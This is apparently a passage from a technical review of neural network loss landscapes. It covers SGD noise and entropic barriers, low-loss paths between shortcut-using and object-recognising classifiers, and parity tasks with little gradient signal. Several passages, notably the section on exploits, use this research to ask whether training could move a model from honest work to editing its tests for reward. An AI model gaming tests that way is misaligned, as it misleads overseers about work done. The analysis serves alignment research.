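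An entropic barrier, like a loss barrier, is a property of a particular path. Noise confines a network only if every low-loss path out of its region passes through areas of higher curvature. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that many low-loss paths connect two networks and that their method, AutoNEB, may favour certain ones. But they found similar bumps in curvature on straight lines between networks that had shared their early training, which makes it less likely that AutoNEB alone produces the bumps.

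### Drift back towards the ends

Di Carlo and colleagues also placed networks part of the way along a path and let noisy training move them. Ordinary SGD quickly carried the networks off the path, so the researchers repeatedly took 15 SGD steps and then moved the network to the nearest point on the path. Projecting it back after every step would have removed the effect they wanted to observe. In the toy model, this would hold x at zero, where the slope in the y direction vanishes.

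Networks that started near one end drifted back to it, and those that started farther from the ends took longer. They returned faster with smaller batches, at a step size of 0.02, and with larger steps, at a batch size of 16, even after allowing for the greater distance that larger steps cover. Adam and SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, both responded more strongly than plain SGD.

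Some of this drift went uphill, because the loss near the end of the path was higher than where the networks had started. An ordinary downhill force can't cause that. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, another study from 2025, uses a formula from physics to describe the trade-off between low loss and room to spread out. Training at a fixed step size minimises U − TS, where U is the average loss, T is the temperature, and S, the entropy, measures how widely the noise spreads the weights. If the temperature is high enough, training can end up in a broad region rather than a narrow one with lower loss.

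Di Carlo and colleagues found that the time a network takes to return grew roughly exponentially with batch size. The simplest version of the theory, in which the force is proportional to η/B, predicts that doubling the batch size should only double the time. The uphill slope may explain the difference, because a fixed slope cancels a larger share of the entropic force as that force weakens, but they did not test this. The relation between noise and η/B is also only approximate. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites measurements in which each layer had its own temperature, which depended on the training settings in a more complex way.

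The drift tests were also much noisier than the end of normal training. The original networks trained with batches of 256 while the step size fell from 0.1 to 0.00016. Momentum of 0.9 acts roughly like a tenfold increase in step size. By the η/B rule, the drift tests therefore had about a third of the noise at the start of the original training, but 200 times the noise at its end. In the final epochs, a network may stay in place mainly because its steps are tiny.

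Because of the projection, the experiment shows only which way the noise pushes *along the path*, and an unconstrained network doesn't stay on the path. There is also a simpler reason such a network never reaches the other solution. In a level region with a million dimensions, a random step is almost perpendicular to the direction of any particular target, so a network wandering there would almost certainly miss another given solution even without an entropic barrier. Entropic barriers therefore better explain why a network keeps returning to its own region than why it fails to find another specific one.

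### Copies that share more of their training

Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the copying experiment of Frankle and colleagues, but measured both loss and curvature along the straight line between the finished copies. They used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and networks of 20 and 110 layers on CIFAR-100. As the copies shared more of their training, the rise in loss between them shrank quickly, while the rise in curvature shrank more slowly. Copies that split late therefore had almost no loss barrier between them, but the curvature still rose along the line.

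They conclude that loss barriers do most to determine a network's region early on, while entropic barriers become relatively more important later. The measurements support the first claim better than the second. To compare the barriers, they divided the highest value on the line by the lowest, separately for loss and for curvature. A larger ratio for curvature doesn't prove that entropy pushes harder than the loss, because the ratios don't measure force. A rise in loss from 0.001 to 0.002 gives a ratio of 2, although the climb is tiny. Doubling the curvature also gives a ratio of 2, but the size of the resulting barrier depends on the temperature and the number of stiff directions.

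*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence, but attributes both stages to noise. Early in training, the networks repeatedly moved from sharp valleys to flatter ones. As the surroundings became flatter, these moves grew rarer until the network stayed in one valley. Stronger noise delayed this freezing and made a flat final valley more likely. Noise can therefore help a network cross between regions early in training, even if it later drives the network back towards the region it has reached.

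Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that entropic barriers may also explain why networks that fit their training data perfectly don't drift into solutions that do worse on new examples. If those solutions lie in sharper regions of the loss landscape, noise would keep training away from them. They present this as a conjecture for future work, and their experiments connect only networks trained in the ordinary way on the same task.

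### How much lower the far end would have to be

The two ends of each path have nearly the same loss, so the difference in loss does almost nothing to drive training from one to the other. An exploit that scored better than the intended behaviour would create a larger difference. Whether training then moved towards the exploit would depend on how steeply the loss falls along the path compared with how quickly the curvature increases.

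Liu and colleagues give the condition for a valley whose floor slopes. Suppose the loss on the floor falls by c per unit of distance, while the curvature across the valley grows in proportion to e^(αy). If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the gradient, the slope pushes forwards with force c and the noise pushes back with force ηασ²/4. Training moves backwards whenever the step size exceeds

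η* = 4c/(ασ²)

With c = 0.01 and α = σ = 1, the threshold is 0.04. A run with a step size of 0.01 moves down the valley, but a run with a step size of 0.1 moves back up it, even though the gradient on the floor points the right way. If 100 stiff directions sharpen together, the threshold is 100 times smaller.

This also means that an entropic barrier can stop blocking the network during a run. Most training schedules reduce the step size towards the end, which weakens the backward force but leaves the slope unchanged. Once the step size falls below the threshold, the network starts moving towards the lower loss. But it now moves in smaller steps and has less training left, so it may not get far.

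The same model gives a rough idea of the loss difference involved. In each stiff direction, noise raises the average loss by T/2, regardless of the curvature. The entropic hill in that direction is T/2 times the logarithm of the factor by which the curvature rises. Adding up the directions gives:

height of the hill = (loss added by noise) × ln(rise in curvature)

Researchers can measure the loss added by noise because it disappears as the step size shrinks. Liu and colleagues did this for GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The final loss fell by about 0.00011 for every reduction of 0.000001 in the final step size, until the step size became very small. At a step size of 0.0006, noise therefore added about 0.066 to the loss. They estimated that this came from about 5 million stiff directions, or 4% of the total.

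If the curvature in all those directions rose tenfold along some path, the hill would be about 0.15 high. If it doubled, the hill would be about 0.05 high. For comparison, a drop of 0.15 in the loss raises the typical probability that a language model gives to the correct next token by about 16%. These heights are calculated from a toy model, not measured along an actual path.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the backward force in GPT-2-small. Without this force, halving the step size and doubling the number of steps should lead to almost the same loss. They compared runs with step sizes of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 and found that the losses nearly matched, so the force was close to zero along the route that training took. Smaller steps did slightly better, which suggests that the valley narrows a little as training proceeds. However, they trained for only a few thousand steps and warn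 that the force could become stronger later. They also did not test a path to a separately trained network, where the curvature may rise much more.

Even a large difference in loss between the two ends may not be enough to get the network over the hill. The loss has to fall before the sharpest point on the path, because beyond that point the curvature decreases and the noise pushes the network forwards. If the loss falls evenly and the curvature is highest halfway along, the loss at the far end has to be lower by about twice the height of the hill. If the loss stays level until close to the far end, as it did in the network with 136 weights, the drop comes too late to help.

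No one seems to have published a measurement of this threshold for a pair of trained networks. The uphill drift shows that the entropic force can overcome an opposing slope in the loss, but Di Carlo and colleagues don't report how steep that slope was. Someone could find the threshold by repeating their test on paths that lead to a clearly better network and reducing the step size until the drift reverses. The most informative pairs would be networks that solve the same task in different ways.

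## Networks that use a shortcut and networks that use the intended feature

A classifier can label a picture correctly by recognising the object in it, or by using an unintended clue that happens to accompany the object, called a shortcut or spurious cue. Two classifiers that both score well, one by recognising the object and the other by using a shortcut, are the nearest laboratory counterpart to an honest model and a model that edits the tests. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) examined whether low-loss paths connect such pairs.

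### A box that gives away the label

The researchers pasted a box of 3 × 3 pixels into CIFAR-10 images and chose its position according to the label, so the box was in one place for aeroplanes and another for cats. They made the box much easier to learn than the objects because networks tend to use the simplest clue that predicts the label.

Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks for 100 epochs, some on the original images and others on datasets in which all or only some of the images (60% or 90%, for example) had a box. They repeated the experiments with two other cues. In CIFAR-100, the colour of the box gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. In a dataset called Dominoes, they attached a small picture of a clothing item to each CIFAR-10 image, with a different item for each class.

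To find out what a network relied on, the researchers tested it on images with the correct box, no box, or a box in a random position. They also kept the correct box but put a picture from another class behind it. A network that uses only the box gets about 10% right when the position is random, since there are ten classes. When the picture is swapped, it still predicts the class indicated by the box.

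A network is invariant to a change in its input if the change does not, on average, increase its loss. Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same changes. A network trained on the original images is invariant to moving the box but not to swapping the picture, while the reverse is true of a network trained only on images with boxes.

"Mechanism" here means the features of the input that a network uses, not how it processes them internally. The definition also depends on which changes the researchers test, so two networks that ignore the box count as similar in this experiment even if one recognises aeroplanes by their wings and the other by the blue sky behind them.

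### A curve connects them, and the mechanism changes along it

Both kinds of network have a low loss on the training images with boxes, one because it uses the box and the other because the box does not affect its predictions, so they are two low points in the same landscape. Lubana and colleagues used the method of Garipov and colleagues to find a low-loss curve between them, for both types of network and all three datasets. The straight line between the two networks had a barrier, and matching their neurons did not remove it.

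The mechanism has to change somewhere along any such path, because the networks at its two ends differ in which image changes they are invariant to. Networks at different points on the curve responded differently when the researchers randomised the box or swapped the picture, even though the loss on images with the correct box stayed low throughout. The loss on the altered images did not stay low along a curve trained on only one version of the images.

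As with the other trained curves, this shows that a path exists, but not that training would follow it.

Lubana and colleagues also offer a proof that a path exists if the networks are sufficiently overparameterised. The proof relies on a theorem about networks with a smooth activation function and at least one more neuron per layer than they need for zero loss. The argument for that theorem starts with copies of a network that have their neurons reordered but compute the same function. But an object network and a box network agree only on the training data, so it is unclear whether one spare neuron per layer is enough to connect them.

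The theorems about layers with more neurons than training examples are a firmer basis, because they depend only on the training loss. Some extra width is necessary, since Zhang and colleagues constructed two-neuron networks whose zero-loss solutions are separated by a barrier.

### What a straight-line barrier says about the mechanism

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains on the straight line between two networks no matter how one reorders their neurons, then the networks use different mechanisms. The converse, that networks with different mechanisms always have a barrier between them, is a separate claim.

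Two networks can use different mechanisms even when every point on the straight line between them has zero loss. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data both inputs always equal the correct answer. The settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have zero loss, and so does every weighted average of them. The midpoint, for example, adds half of each input, which gives the correct answer. Yet the two settings use different mechanisms, because randomising x₂ ruins only the predictions of the model that relies on it.

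For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, Lubana and colleagues argue that the converse does hold when the two features differ in complexity. The networks in their proof average their neurons' outputs and have zero loss on the training data. The main idea comes from how a single neuron responds to a single training example along the straight line between the two networks. The neuron's total input changes at a steady rate, so its output does too, except that the output's graph bends upwards if the neuron switches on or off.

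The network's output is an average of such curves, and it equals the correct answer at both ends. If any neuron switches between active and inactive, the output falls below the correct answer in between, as in the earlier two-neuron example. The loss can be zero along the whole line only if the same neurons, after reordering, are active for the same examples in both networks.

Now suppose one network uses a feature that separates the classes with a single threshold, while the other uses a feature whose values alternate between the classes and so needs four thresholds. Lubana and colleagues argue that the neurons of these networks must be active for different examples, so no reordering can match them. This last step is less rigorous than the rest because they don't derive how often the neurons are active, only assert it. The theorem also doesn't give the height of the barrier.

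They present the theorem as verifying their conjecture in a simple case, but it supports the converse. Proving the conjecture would require showing that networks with the same mechanism can always be joined by a straight low-loss line after their neurons are reordered. They have some evidence for this from networks with 512 hidden neurons. After reordering, a straight low-loss line joined two networks that had both learned the four-threshold feature. A network trained on data containing both features used only the simpler one, and a straight low-loss line joined it to a network trained on the simpler feature alone.

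Kiss and colleagues still found large barriers after matching ResNets of ordinary width. This is evidence against the conjecture, unless the matching missed the right order of units or the networks differ in some feature that nobody tested. Researchers can't rule out either possibility, so the conjecture is hard to refute.

Later publications disagree about the claim's status. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits Lubana and colleagues with proving it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, says that research has demonstrated it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, correctly calls it a conjecture.

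A barrier between *unmatched* networks is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms. For example, the transformers that Konda trained on elliptic curves were similar but had a barrier between them when unmatched.

### Clean data can leave the shortcut in place

If a network has learned to use the box, an obvious remedy is to fine-tune it (train it further) on images without boxes. Lubana and colleagues did this for 100 epochs with several initial step sizes.

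With a small or medium step size, a straight low-loss line still joined the fine-tuned network to the original, and the network still relied on the box whenever an image had one. With a large step size, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned network stopped relying on the box. The mechanism also changed, even with small steps, if every image in the original training had a box, because the original network had learned nothing useful about the objects and had to change to classify images without boxes.

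In a harder test, the researchers had only 2,500 clean images for fine-tuning. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when 70% of the original 47,500 training images had boxes. The last column shows how often the network named the class indicated by the box when the picture came from another class.

| Method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Followed the box despite another picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
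| Ordinary fine-tuning, step size 0.01 | 75.8% | 98.6% | 27.7% | 78.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, step size 0.001 | 74.9% | 98.8% | 16.3% | 91.1% |
| Retraining only the last layer | 70.9% | 95.8% | 29.9% | 65.8% |
| Retraining the last layer, then the whole network | 69.6% | 87.3% | 18.7% | 72.5% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 8.6% |
| The same without its barrier term | 75.9% | 90% | 72.1% | 18.6% |
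| The same without its invariance term | 72.9% | 65.2% | 71.3% | 8.3% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network recognises objects fairly well when there is no box. When there is a box, the network mostly follows it, even if the picture contradicts it. Testing only on clean images would therefore not reveal that the network still relies on the shortcut.

The clean images probably fail to remove the shortcut because they contain no box. Without a box, the parts of the network that respond to boxes contribute little to the output, so the gradient barely changes them. On images with boxes in random positions, relying on the box would increase the network's loss.

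Training a new network from scratch is not a good alternative with so few clean images. A network trained on the 2,500 images alone ignored the box but classified only 47.5% of images correctly. Fine-tuning with a large step size also removed the reliance on the box, but it often made the network much worse at recognising objects.

### Making a barrier on purpose

Lubana and colleagues used their conjecture to design a different remedy. If a barrier indicates a new mechanism, then pushing the network to a place where a barrier separates it from its old self might change its mechanism. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, minimises the sum of three terms:

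- **Clean loss:** the ordinary loss on the clean images.
- **Barrier term:** |1 − L(P)|, where P is a random point on the straight line to the original network, usually near the middle, and L(P) is the loss there on images with boxes.
- **Invariance term:** for each class, the squared distance between the network's average internal response to images from the original training set, with their boxes, and its average response to clean images. The method averages this over the classes.

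The barrier term is smallest when the loss at P is 1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct label. Without this target, the optimiser could increase the loss at P without limit.

The method worked well on CIFAR-10. When 70% of the original images had a box, accuracy was 72.3% with a random box, almost the same as without one. When the box's class differed from the picture's, the network predicted the box's class only 8.6% of the time, which is about chance.

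Removing one term at a time shows that the barrier alone does not explain this success. On CIFAR-10, removing the barrier term left accuracy with a random box almost unchanged, although the network still gained a good deal from a correct box. On CIFAR-100, however, removing it reduced accuracy with a random cue from 34.7% to 13.7%.

Removing the invariance term caused a different problem in Dominoes. With cues in 80% of the original training images, the fine-tuned network correctly classified 71.3% of images without a cue but only 20.1% of images with the correct cue. It had learned to avoid the answer that the cue indicated, which also creates a barrier. The barrier term therefore moves a network away from its old mechanism but doesn't determine which mechanism replaces it.

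These results moderately support the conjecture. Creating a barrier usually changed the mechanism, but the experiments used only networks fine-tuned from the same original, and most also used another term that discouraged use of the cue. On CIFAR-100, with cues in 90% of the original images, the method left the network still following the cue 46% of the time when the picture contradicted it.

The *AI Alignment* survey presents connectivity-based fine-tuning as a promising way to move models from spurious features to the intended ones. However, the method requires examples known not to contain the spurious feature, and developers who are unaware of the shortcut cannot easily assemble them. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) reports overcoming spurious correlations without specialised assumptions about the task, loss or network design,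 but only in simple settings.

The experiment also confirms that a network can leave its region when the objective changes. The new loss sloped down away from the region, and the barrier measured along the straight line with the old loss did not prevent the move.

### Text classifiers that fall into clusters

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined text classifiers in which no one had planted a cue. The classifiers' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to say yes if the two sentences contain the same words. This fails for "The doctor thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the doctor". A diagnostic test called HANS collects such cases.

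Juneja and colleagues compared 100 copies of the pre-trained language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on this task. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the last layer. For each pair, Juneja and colleagues measured the *convexity gap*, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the straight line between the two models. This measure detects a bump that rises from a dip in the middle of the line, which the usual barrier formula can miss.

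The models formed two clusters, the smaller with 12 models, and barriers were lower within each cluster than between them. On ordinary test sentences, the larger cluster averaged 84.4% accuracy and the smaller one 83.9%. On the HANS sentences where word overlap gives the wrong answer, they averaged 30.1% and 9.6% respectively. The researchers also ran an algorithm to reorder the models' neurons so that they matched better, but it left the order unchanged, as one would expect of copies with a common starting point.

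Both clusters used shortcuts. The larger cluster's accuracy of 30.1% is well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it also relied heavily on word overlap. Its models were more sensitive to grammar, but this led them to another shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any complete phrase inside it. This assumption fails for "If the doctor slept, the nurse left", which does not imply that the doctor slept.

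Juneja and colleagues also found clusters on a second task, in which 100 BERT models were trained to classify whether two questions meant the same thing. During fine-tuning, some models near the edge of the weaker cluster drifted towards the better one, while models near the weaker cluster's centre became more firmly established there. The researchers concluded that the clusters are separate local minima that trap training.

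Their own appendix shows that this conclusion is too strong. They easily found a curved path of nearly constant loss between a model that relied on word overlap and one that relied on it less. Performance on HANS was worse along this path than at its better end, although the ordinary loss hardly changed. The straight-line barriers therefore don't show that the models are trapped in their clusters. The models may stay there because nothing pushes them along such paths, or because of the entropic barriers that Di Carlo and colleagues describe.

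The link between the clusters and the models' strategies is also less general than the main result suggests. On the question task, the two clusters differed more clearly in their ordinary scores than in their diagnostic test scores, so the clusters may partly reflect how well each model had learned the task. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of the 48 models accounted for all the substantial barriers, and it did better than the others on unfamiliar kinds of sentences.

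RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pre-trained for longer, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. When the researchers trained BERT's last layer first and then the whole model, the barriers became much smaller and the strong clustering disappeared. The clusters therefore depend on the pre-trained model and the training method, and are not a general feature of text classifiers.

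*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) adds indirect evidence. It fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, several times from the same checkpoint on small samples of images. Straight lines of low loss connected the tested pairs of SGD solutions. On satellite photographs, the best point on the line had a test loss about 0.069 lower than the better endpoint. These results fit the view that fine-tuned image models usually share a low-loss region, but they don't show what happens when one of the models uses a shortcut, because the study did not test which features the models used.

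*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) studies what might move training from one kind of feature to the other. It defines a shortcut as a feature that is easy to learn but misleading, and a core feature as one that is strictly correct. It predicts that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts in the long run, while the noise of small batches favours core features. If so, noise could push a network away from a shortcut even when both features give the same loss. But Lubana and colleagues trained with batches of 256 and their networks still learned the box, even when some training images had no box, so any such push was too weak or too slow to matter there.

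### What carries over to exploits

The box experiments show that a low-loss path can connect networks that produce the same answers for different reasons, and that the training loss may not change noticeably along the way. A barrier on the straight line between two such networks is therefore weak evidence that an honest model will stay honest.

The result on clean images may carry over as well. Suppose a model has learned to edit the tests whenever it can, and its developers then train it on tasks where the tests are locked. The model could get better at solving those tasks and still edit tests when it can, because the new training never penalises editing. This is an inference from image classifiers, but developers could test the remedy it suggests, which is to include tasks where the model can edit the tests but gets no reward for doing so.

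The experiments are weaker evidence about whether training would move a network from the intended behaviour to an exploit. The box is easier to learn than the object, so a new network learns the shortcut early, and fine-tuning is then meant to move it to the intended feature. But an exploit may be harder to find than the honest solution. For example, to edit the tests, a model has to locate them and change them without breaking the program that runs them.

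An object network and a box network both have almost no loss on the training images, so little would drive either towards the other. An exploit, by contrast, can score better than the intended behaviour, which is another reason for caution. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploits as maximising the measured reward.

After ordinary fine-tuning with the larger step size, the network classified 98.6% of new images correctly with a box but only 75.8% without one. An object network trained on a constant supply of new boxed images would therefore also become more accurate by using the box.

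The usual loss for classifiers is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. As the network's score for that label rises, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p. If p is 0.75, the rate is 0.25, so even a faint response to the box would reduce the loss immediately, and strengthening it would reduce the loss further. There is therefore probably a downhill route from the object network to one that also uses the box, although Lubana and colleagues did not test this direction.

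This route depends on a network being able to use the box a little while still using the object. It also depends on each training image having a correct label, so that the gradient favors even a slight improvement. Reinforcement learning has no such labels. A model learns instead from the rewards for its own actions, so if it never tries to edit a test, it gets no information about how editing would be rewarded.

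## Tasks whose gradient carries almost no signal

On some tasks, a network that is almost right scores no better than one that guesses, so the gradient carries almost no information about where the solution lies, even when every example is correctly labeled. Training can therefore fail on these tasks without a barrier in the loss landscape.

### A label that depends on a hidden subset

The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of d bits, and its label is "odd" or "even" depending on the sum of the bits in a fixed, hidden subset of positions. If the subset is positions 1, 3 and 4, those bits of the input 10110 sum to 3, so its label is "odd".

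A nearly correct guess at the subset is no more accurate than random guessing. Suppose a network finds all three positions but also includes position 2. It then gives the wrong answer whenever bit 2 is a one, which happens half the time.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons on random parities of d bits. This is more than enough neurons to represent any such parity. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. The researchers saw no sign that local minima or saddle points were responsible.

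The data contain enough information to find the hidden subset. Each labelled example gives one linear equation about it, and for 30-bit inputs, 40 random examples determine it more than 99.9% of the time. A computer can solve those equations almost instantly, but gradient descent doesn't use that method.

### How little the gradient reveals

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked how much the gradient at a given parameter setting would change if the hidden subset were different. They proved this bound:

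variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / (number of possible targets)

Here a target is one possible labelling rule, such as one parity. G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of the gradient of the network's *output*. The bound applies to any set of mutually uncorrelated targets, such as different parities.

The reason is easiest to see with half the squared error as the loss. The derivative for one parameter is the average, over all inputs, of

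(output − label) × g

where g is the rate at which the output changes with that parameter. The hidden subset affects only the average of label × g, which is the correlation between the label and g. If we square the correlations of g with all 2ᵈ parities and add them up, the total is exactly the average of g². The parities have to share this fixed total, so a typical parity gets only 1/2ᵈ of it.

Taking the square root gives the size of the part of the gradient that depends on the target:

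| Bits | Possible parities | Standard deviation of the target-dependent part, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.03 G |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁵ G |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ G |

With 30 bits, SGD would need batches of roughly a billion examples to shrink the noise to the size of the signal. With 100 bits, the signal is far smaller than the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers common in training, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of a number's size. The rest of the gradient is the same for nearly every target. Under squared error, it pushes the output towards zero, which amounts to giving no answer.

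### Why extra width does not restore the signal

The bound holds for every architecture. Adding neurons lengthens the gradient, but the bound divides by the number of possible targets, which doesn't depend on the network. A wider network therefore has more parameters, all with nearly uninformative gradients.

Enlarging the input and the network together adds dimensions to the landscape but removes almost all of the gradient's signal. In the experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, going from 10 to 30 bits increased the number of weights between the inputs and the hidden neurons from 1,000 to 9,000, while the limit on the relative variance became about a million times smaller.

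Extreme width is an exception. If a network had one hidden neuron for each of the 2³⁰ parities of 30 bits, the gradient for the output weights would immediately identify the right neuron. The bound would still hold, but G² would grow to about 2³⁰, so the signal would no longer be small in absolute terms. For 100 bits, the network would need about 10³⁰ neurons.

The bound also doesn't prove that SGD must fail. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon point out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual examples, because each gradient depends on its example's label. The information disappears only when the gradients are averaged. In an earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), they say they believe that gradient descent could learn parity in polynomial time from carefully designed starting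 weights. Such weights would in effect build another algorithm into the network. For ordinary networks with random starting weights, the bound and the failed experiments are strong evidence that gradient descent can't learn large random parities in practice.

### When only a few bits matter

The signal is much stronger if the hidden subset is known to be small. If 3 of 50 bits matter, there are only 19,600 possible subsets, and the bound allows the target-dependent part of the gradient to be up to about 0.7% of G. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that ordinary networks do learn such parities.

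The experiments used problems with 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 mattered, and 15 kinds of network, ranging from a single neuron with an oscillating response to layers of 1,000 neurons. Every kind learned every problem within 100,000 steps, although a few small networks and a transformer needed batches of at least 16 examples. The standard was lenient, since a configuration passed if 20% of its 25 runs reached perfect accuracy at the best of four step sizes.

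The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the number of bits n, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits k. This growth is close to a theoretical limit for methods that use only noisy averages. It is much faster than searching all 2ⁿ subsets, but still slow when k is large. With 100 bits, 10 of them relevant, there are 17 trillion possible sets of relevant bits, and the signal is at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ of G. The measured exponent also rose with n, so results from small problems may underestimate the steps needed for larger ones.

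In a typical run, the error stayed at chance level for most of training and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that this was not a random search that eventually got lucky. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any other, but none of a million runs finished unusually early. The length of a run also depended mainly on its starting weights and much less on the examples it saw.

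From the start of training, the gradient carries a weak but consistent signal about which bits matter. Barak and colleagues analysed a single ReLU neuron whose weights all begin at 1, with the bits written as +1 and −1. For 31 bits of which 4 matter, their formula gives an average gradient of about 0.0025 for each relevant weight and 0.0003 for each irrelevant one. Averaging over about 80,000 examples reduces the noise in one weight's gradient to 0.0025. SGD can spread those examples over many small batches, because the signal adds up while much of the noise cancels.

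A simplified network shows why the loss stays flat in the meantime. Divide 100 bits into four groups of 25, with one relevant bit in each group. The network computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the four sums together, and the sign of the product is its answer. If all the weights start at 1, the average gradient changes only the four relevant weights. Each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other three, so their common value w grows at the rate w³. Under exact gradient descent with very small steps, this gives:

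| Share of the time to perfect accuracy | Relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 50.0% |
| 80% | 2.2 | 52% |
| 96% | 4.9 | 62% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 88% |

The relevant weights grow throughout training, but accuracy barely changes until their effect is comparable to that of the 24 irrelevant bits in each group. Barak and colleagues proved that with three or more groups, the share of training time spent at an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the groups get larger. In real networks, they tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure rose while accuracy was flat and distinguished networks that were making progress from networks trained on noise.

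In wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the k-th power, the error fell steadily from the beginning, so not every network has a flat stretch.

On a problem with 40 bits of which 3 mattered, wider networks learned faster only up to a point. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reports that width can still reduce the amount of data needed. When the training set is limited, a wider network is more likely to contain a few neurons whose starting weights happen to let them learn from fewer examples. The two results are compatible because Barak and colleagues had measured training steps with a constant supply of new examples.

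### Partial credit

A task can involve many bits and still be easy if its parts can be learned one after another. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, made this precise. With bits written as +1 and −1, the parity of a subset is simply the product of its bits. Compare these two targets, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are three unknown positions among d inputs:

z₁z₂z₃

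z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

Finding one or two of the right bits doesn't reduce the loss on the first target, but finding z₁ alone reduces it on the second. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ provides a clear signal about z₂, and the last term then does the same for z₃. A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has the property, but z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ doesn't, because z₃z₄ adds two new bits at once.

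Abbe and colleagues proved that this property is necessary for a wide network with one hidden layer to learn from a number of examples proportional to d. It is also sufficient, except for special choices of the terms' coefficients.

In a second paper, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, estimated the cost of larger jumps. They define the leap as the largest number of new bits that any term adds, using the order of terms that keeps this number smallest. They conjecture that SGD needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, this gives:

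| Target | Leap | Steps with 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1 million |
| z₁z₂ ⋯ z₈ | 8 | 100 trillion |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ + z₁z₂ ⋯ z₈ | 4 | 1 million |

The last two targets depend on the same eight bits, but the last one has an extra term that rewards finding the first four. This term makes learning about 100 million times faster.

Training on such a target moves from one saddle point to the next. The loss stays almost flat near each saddle while the network picks out the next group of bits, then drops. Abbe and colleagues saw this pattern with 100 inputs and a target whose terms contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The delay at these saddles is much longer than the escape times calculated earlier for typical saddles on random surfaces, because the downhill slope gets shallower as the leap gets larger.

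The general formula remains a conjecture. A version has been proved for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, using networks with one hidden layer and a modified form of SGD. All these results also assume that the inputs are independent of one another. In real data, correlations between inputs could give gradient descent a signal for partial progress that the target itself doesn't provide.

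Developers can also train a network on the intermediate steps of a task. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks several small pictures at once, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The label was the parity of the slopes. Networks trained only on this label learned more slowly as the number of pictures grew, and with enough pictures they made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks also trained on the slope in each picture did much better in only 2,500 steps.

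### Memorising first and generalising later

Hidden progress can also occur when the training loss is already very small. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and performs badly on new ones. Much later, still training on the same examples, it begins to get the new ones right. Barak and colleagues saw this on parities when they limited the number of training examples.

The best-understood case is modular addition, in which a sum wraps around to zero at a fixed number. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000.

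By examining the trained weights, they worked out how the network adds. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles and going past 113 becomes completing a turn. For inputs a and b, the score of each possible answer c is a sum of waves of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every wave peaks at the correct c, but the waves have different frequencies k, so they largely cancel at the wrong answers. This network used five of the 56 possible frequencies. Removing any one of them made performance much worse, while removing everything else from the output reduced the loss by 70%.

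Nanda and colleagues then went back through the training run and measured how much the network relied on these five frequencies. They found three phases:

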